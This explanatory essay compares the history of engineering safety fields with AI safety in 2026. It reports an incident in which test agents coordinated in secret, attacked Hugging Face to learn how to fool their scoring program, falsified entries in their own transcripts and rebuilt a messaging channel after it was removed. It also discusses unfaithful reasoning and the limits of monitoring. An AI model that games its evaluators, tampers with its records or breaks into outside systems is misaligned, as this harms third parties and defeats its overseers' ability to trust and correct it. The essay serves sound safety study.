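Boilers fit the popular idea that disasters create safety fields, although effective inspection took decades to arrive. Bridges are the clearest counterexample, because their designers responded to three famous collapses by changing their own rules and methods. The breaking of the Enigma cipher was a disaster for the German armed forces, but the Allies kept it secret for about thirty years.

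Most of the separate fields started before the disasters that later enlarged them. Luck also plays a large part in when a disaster happens. Perrow cites a US government calculation, made after Bhopal, that 17 chemical releases in the United States in 20 years could have become another Bhopal. None did, because the other conditions were missing. A catastrophe may require a large release, the wrong wind, a crowded neighbourhood and no warning, all at once. If each of the last three happened half the time, independently of the others, only one large release in eight would become a catastrophe. A technology can therefore be dangerous for a long time without a disaster that draws attention to it.

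Insurers do not always have an interest in safety. They helped build up boiler inspection but did much less for early cars. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could make more money by moving premiums between currencies than by inspecting property. It hired more traders and cut its inspectors, who then had to accept riskier buildings. The trading profits more than covered the extra claims, but the public faced more fires and explosions.

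Legal pressure also fits only some of the cases. The steamboat law of 1852 created a lasting inspection service, and a court order helped bring about the Reactor Safety Study. The Air Force was a customer rather than a lawmaker, but its contracts had much the same effect on missile companies. But ICI developed its methods without a law requiring them, and bridge codes have guided designers for generations without producing a separate profession.

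All the separate fields had somebody willing to pay for them, whether an army, a company, an insurer or a government. This explains little, because no field can employ specialists without money.

### When safety is a separate job

Separability matches the outcomes in the table better than any other explanation. A chemical plant can run with a faulty relief valve, a car can run well with a rigid steering column, and bacteria will grow in a flask whether or not they infect the technician. For bridges and ciphers, working and being safe are much closer to the same thing. Software belongs in both groups because its uses differ so much.

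Recombinant DNA is the worst counterexample. An experiment can succeed even if the altered bacteria escape, so safety was clearly separable from the science, but no new profession appeared. The explanation still holds if the existing biosafety profession counts as the one recombinant DNA needed. That reading is reasonable, but it also shows how easily a supporter could explain away a counterexample.

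Separability is also a matter of degree. Safety and function overlap more in bridges than in chemical plants, but a bridge can still do its ordinary job while being too weak for a rare load, as the Tay Bridge did when it carried trains before a storm destroyed it.

A more serious difficulty is that organisations partly decide whether safety is a separate job. In the 1950s the Air Force treated missile safety as part of every designer's work, and a few years later it required specialists, though the safety work had not become any easier to separate from design. Once a profession exists, its work looks distinct, so the rating may partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to explain.

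### Preparing decades ahead

If safety fields usually depend on failures, near misses or tests, it should be rare for people to solve a serious problem long before it arrives. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for cases in which people had worked on a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their efforts were working. The aim was to help judge current preparations for advanced AI.

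One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 candidates and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The survey found no clear example, although six cases seemed worth a closer look. The highest score was 7.1, for early warnings about antibiotic resistance. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of the danger in his 1945 Nobel lecture. The researcher gave 7.2 to an earlier case, the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. The Asilomar conference scored about 5.7, close to the average.

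The candidates differed most from the ideal on absence of feedback, where they averaged 3.8 out of 10 and none scored above 7. Even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually had something to learn from. Switzerland, for example, planned its mountain defences against an invasion that never came, but it could see from other countries' wars which weapons and tactics worked.

AI Impacts offered two interpretations. Feedback may be more plentiful than people expect, in which case those preparing for advanced AI will probably get some too. Or AI may be unusual in how little feedback is available. The survey cannot show which is right, and scores based on half an hour's reading are very uncertain. If the researcher's highest estimates were right, more than half the candidates might have outscored Szilard.

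The eight technologies fit the plentiful-feedback explanation better. The switch to quantum-safe ciphers is perhaps the best example of early action among them, and AI Impacts gave an open-source project to develop such ciphers a promising score of 6.8. But cryptographers still had feedback, because they could test each candidate cipher by attacking it without waiting for a quantum computer.

### How much eight cases can show

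With so few cases, an explanation can fit well by accident. Suppose nine explanations were worthless, and somebody had rated each technology "yes" or "no" on each one by tossing a coin. The chance that a given explanation would match at least seven of eight outcomes is 9 in 256, or about 3.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the nine would is about 28 per cent. Separability's good fit is therefore encouraging but far from conclusive.

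The ratings also depend on judgement. Another person might reasonably call boilers highly opaque in 1850, or treat software safety as a separate field. The choice of case for biotechnology makes a particularly large difference. If that column described recombinant DNA instead of germ laboratories, its outcome would change from a separate field to rules within existing institutions, and autonomy, harm to third parties and separability would each gain a counterexample.

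The choice of technologies is another weakness. All eight were important enough for people to write their histories. Thousands of ordinary machines never acquired a safety discipline, and some may have been as separable or unpredictable as a chemical plant. A fairer test would start from a long list of technologies chosen without regard to what happened to them.

Finally, the fields copied one another. Fault trees spread from missiles to reactors and software, ICI's hazard analysis followed the nuclear industry's, and Haddon borrowed from the study of disease. Eight cases that influenced one another provide less evidence than eight independent ones. Copying also made new fields easier to start, so a later field may have needed a weaker cause than an earlier one. Kletz could borrow a way of setting priorities, whereas the missile engineers of 1960 had to work out much of their method themselves.

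## Which of these properties advanced AI has

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 work as agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers. They are very different from the systems of about 2014, when AI safety consisted of a few small institutes. A fair comparison with the older fields uses the 2014 systems, because AI safety was forming then, although its researchers now have to deal with agents.

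| Property | AI around 2014 | AI in late 2026 | Closest older case to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Some | High | Missiles |
| Opacity | Some | High | Boilers before the 1830s |
| Autonomy | Low | High | Escaped germs |
| Harm from one failure | Low | Disputed, possibly very high | Reactors |
| Trial and error too harmful | No | Partly | Chemical plants |
| Harm to third parties | Varies | Yes | Chemical plants |
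| Safety separable from function | Partly | Partly | Software |

On the evidence of 2014 alone, AI looked much like other software. The properties in the third column were still only expectations.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs these events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

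Many of the agents had received impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring program so they could fool it.

Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists five things she got wrong before she joined the investigation. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that any messages between them were incidental, and that they wanted to steal answers. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to tamper with the records of their work. Cotra works at METR, so she was better placed than most people to guess correctly.

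The general pattern was easier to foresee. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described machines that cheat for rewards ten years earlier. Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* noted that about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the test could not be exploited in the intended way, and that impossible tasks are known to provoke cheating. As with the faults in the Atlas missile silos, the individual problems were familiar, but nobody had anticipated how they would combine.

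The incident is also strong evidence of autonomy. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some of those passed parts of it on. Unlike escaped bacteria, these agents could plan. They had read a research paper about the test and worked around what they thought it described.

The agents were less independent than germs in one respect, because OpenAI had started every one of them and they needed its computers to keep running. Cotra's personal forecast is that agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months of the incident. One reader of her essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. That would make little difference to their autonomy, since microbes are autonomous without having intentions.

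### What researchers can explain afterwards

Opacity concerns what people can find out after the event, and the investigators found out a good deal. Agents of this kind write out their reasoning as they work, in a text called a chain of thought. From this text, the investigators learned why many agents had joined the attack, and that one had recognised it as malicious and refused to take part.

But a chain of thought is an imperfect record. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. The agents in the July incident also interfered with their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained at least one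 false entry, which showed a different command from the one the agent had run.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse it. The model they mostly used had played a minor part in the incident, as commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* pointed out. One AI analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive.

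Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a model instead of relying on its written reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how one of Anthropic's smaller models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an internal pattern for Texas that led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with a pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the Texas pattern was a cause of the original answer.

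The same researchers found that a model can describe its own method incorrectly. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of them short. That is far from explaining why training produced hundreds of agents willing to join an attack that lasted for days. A neural network has no equivalent of the faulty lines of code that engineers found in the Therac-25.

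Secrecy adds to the problem. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to about two and a half weeks of activity and seven questions, and the investigators could not query the model mainly responsible because the company had shut it down. Their remit also excluded how the agents' motives arose in training. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, including their origins in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

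### How much harm experts expect

The July attack compromised part of one company's systems, which is minor compared with the disasters at Flixborough or Bhopal. Estimates of how bad an AI failure could be still depend mostly on judgement.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

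For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level if companies and governments took no further precautions. The table lists the five risks with the highest expected severity.

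| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without further precautions | Chance with practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Combining these figures as if the risks were independent would be a mistake. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask about the combined chance and the catastrophes are probably linked.

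The individual figures may also be too high. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more probable than practised forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030, though one tournament defined a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths. The survey's figures differ from those on forecasting platforms by up to about a factor of ten.

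The survey also covers harm that adds up over many failures, as well as harm from a single one. Losses of $100 billion from false information would probably come from a huge number of small deceptions, like the yearly toll of car crashes. Dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks are closer to the single large accident that missile and reactor engineers feared.

The experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible for prevention. Users and the public are therefore much like people living beside a chemical plant, who depend on precautions that others have to take.

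### Whether lessons can keep pace

OpenAI had an earlier, smaller failure to learn from. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), the company discovered in early July that agents were exchanging messages. After a security incident on 4 July, it removed their ability to post messages. Within days, agents had found another way to communicate, because the fix had not removed whatever led them to look for one.

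The attack on Hugging Face led to larger changes. OpenAI slowed its development of advanced models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began watching agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely. Learning by trial and error was still possible in 2026 because both OpenAI and Hugging Face survived the error.

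AI developers also get feedback much faster than the nuclear industry did. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July test, so a failure that affects one run in 10,000 could appear within days. But the results apply to the model tested, and a new model may behave differently.

New models are arriving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The benchmark estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

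Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. He still thinks the central finding is significant, since METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

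If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Her reasoning works like this with simple numbers:

1. Suppose half of the progress used to come from larger computers and half from better methods.
2. If computers keep improving at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (½ + 3 × ½ = 2).
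3. Better methods depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power stays on its old path, tripling the output takes nine times as much work (√9 = 3).

Cotra's own estimate is about tenfold, because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

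Safety researchers can use the same AI tools, so they won't necessarily fall behind as progress speeds up. But investigations, negotiations over access and new laws still take people's time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic's models had by then improved as much as they previously would have in more than seven months.

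That delay matters more for some lessons than for others. A rule that test machines should have no route to outside computers could stay useful for many generations of models, but a monitor that recognises one trick may be out of date within months. Even working out what a new model can do is getting harder, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports for skills used in AI research.

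### Can engineers specify what a general agent should do?

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that developers could make AI safe by adopting practices common in other engineering professions. He thought people worried about extinction were making a serious mistake by rejecting those practices wholesale. In 2022 he proposed hundreds of pages of specifications of how AI should behave in each area of use and how much error would be acceptable.

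Steven Byrnes, the physicist who wrote *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replied that those practices depend on knowledge nobody has about a general agent. His former colleagues built the solar probe's sensor roughly as follows:

1. They established exactly what the device had to do in every situation that mattered.
2. They worked out the conditions it would face, such as heat, vibration and radiation.
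3. They understood it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts.
4. They compared those predictions with detailed measurements from many tests, to reveal anything they had overlooked.

Nobody could specify in advance everything that an AI agent able to found and run a company should do. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running its cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist yet. An agent that could build such a business would be valuable because its owners would not have to tell it what to do.

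One objection is that engineers need to specify only what the agent must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes thinks a clever agent that follows the letter of these prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, while one that follows their spirit would need only a single instruction not to do bad things. Either way, nobody knows how to build an agent that reliably obeys.

The July incident supports him on this point. Wijk and colleagues found agents that joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. A longer specification would not have helped much if the agents already knew they were breaking the rules.

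A comment on Byrnes's essay offers a better version of the objection, based on Nancy Leveson's methods. Engineers first list the outcomes they want to prevent, then the states of the whole system in which those outcomes could occur. If lightning would destroy a device, for example, they design the system so that the device is never outside in a thunderstorm. For an AI test, a hazardous state might be one in which agents can reach another company's computers, which engineers can try to prevent without relying on the agents to obey. The objection is strong for agents in a laboratory, but the method is harder to apply to an agent whose job is to deal with the outside world.

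Another reader suggested making AI very reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes replied that reliability in familiar conditions is different from robustness in new ones. A car that almost never fails on a warm, dry indoor track may still crash at high speed in cold rain. He expects conditions to differ just as much between safe tests of advanced agents and a world where millions of them act freely.

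A third suggestion was to build a reliable system from many agents that check one another. But copies of the same model may fail together, like reactor pumps serviced by the same crew. Hundreds of agents joined one attack, which suggests that this is a serious possibility.

Achiam and Byrnes disagree less about standards than their exchange suggests. Byrnes considers established engineering practices the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time. He thinks AI researchers do not yet understand their systems well enough to apply these practices, and that AI companies lack the time, the culture and, for the most part, even the desire to do so.

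### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University doubt that AI needs exceptional treatment. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people remained in control.

They expect the transformation to be gradual, because an invention affects most people only after companies have turned it into products and organisations have changed how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Adoption tends to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Slow adoption leaves time to learn from failures while they are small.

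Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without first making every model trustworthy. Other industries already use audits, monitoring, limits on access and equipment that fails safely. If an AI system misunderstood instructions in disastrous ways, it would probably fail at minor jobs first, so few organisations would trust it with important ones.

They add that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because harm depends on how people use it. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request may contain nothing to show whether they are advertising a product or stealing passwords. Email filters and other defences outside the model can be better at stopping the theft.

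If they are right, AI mostly needs the methods that other industries already have. Recorded Future's analysis of the July incident, *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, supports this. It argues that the operators' failure to monitor the agents and prepare for unauthorised activity was a greater concern than the agents' hacking ability. Recorded Future sells security services, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but better isolation of the test machines might well have prevented the attack.

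Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that people were already adopting AI very quickly, often without waiting for their institutions to approve it. They also argued that AI could speed up AI research inside a few companies long before the rest of the economy adapted.

METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence for the second point. The Hugging Face attack also shows that slow adoption provides only limited protection. The agents harmed an outsider while they were in a company's internal test, not in a product that hospitals or banks had chosen to use.

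The same incident is a problem for the idea that small tests will expose a dangerous system before anyone trusts it. The agents worked hard to fool the program that scored them, and a more successful attempt could make an unsafe agent look dependable. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and OpenAI did discover what its agents were doing. So far, events in 2026 have weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about pace more than their argument about control.

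### One field, many specialisms or ordinary engineering

A general-purpose technology might do better with a separate group of safety specialists for each use, as software has in some industries. An AI system that recommends drug doses and one that drives a lorry can cause very different accidents. A doctor is more likely than an AI researcher to notice that a recommended dose is dangerous for a child.

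However, many products may run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could affect hospitals, banks and lorries at once. Each industry's specialists would see only part of the problem. Saeri and colleagues note that precautions built into a model can in principle reduce many risks together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working in any of these industries, so no industry's safety specialists would have been responsible for them.

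Another proposal is to make safety part of ordinary AI engineering, as it is in bridge design. Developers have a commercial reason to fix a chatbot that ignores its users. They have already adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, and one reader of Byrnes's essay noted that much of the safety work on current chatbots is writing detailed rules for their behaviour. Those rules seem to work reasonably well in everyday use.

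This proposal works best where an unsafe system is also useless. In July, the agents could try to get a passing score by doing things that nobody wanted, so success did not require safety. A company under pressure could be satisfied with the score. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to society.

AI engineers also have much less experience to base a safety code on than bridge designers and boiler makers had, and some of that experience may not apply to the next model.

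### Where nuclear comparisons help and fail

Researchers who want a stronger safety system for AI often draw lessons from nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons have one narrow use, whereas AI has many uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree more about its dangers than about those of nuclear weapons.

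Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly. It can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In 1946, for example, the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Researchers conclude from this that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

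The philosopher Toby Ord objects to postponing much AI safety research until just before developers can build very powerful AI, when they will know more about the system. He points out that even the wartime atomic bomb project could not keep its ideas from Soviet spies. If similar leaks kept rivals close behind, the leading AI developer would have very little time for safety work at the end.

Nuclear history also suggests why cooperation on safety can be difficult. Jeffrey Ding studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

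Hatz's defence is persuasive for lessons like these, but it makes the analogy hard to prove wrong. If both similarities and differences provide lessons, almost any comparison will seem useful. A better test is whether AI shares the particular feature that made a nuclear policy or method succeed or fail.

Ord's argument passes this test reasonably well, since AI developers also have close rivals and secrets that can leak. Proposals to control AI by controlling its ingredients pass only partly. Governments can track advanced computer chips somewhat as they track uranium, but once a model exists, people can copy it as easily as any other file.

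Fault trees transfer less well, because they depend on failure rates for individual parts. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers combined, none of which has a known failure rate. Engineers can still draw a fault tree for the locks, monitors and people around an AI system, but they have no comparable way to calculate the chance that the model will try to get past them.
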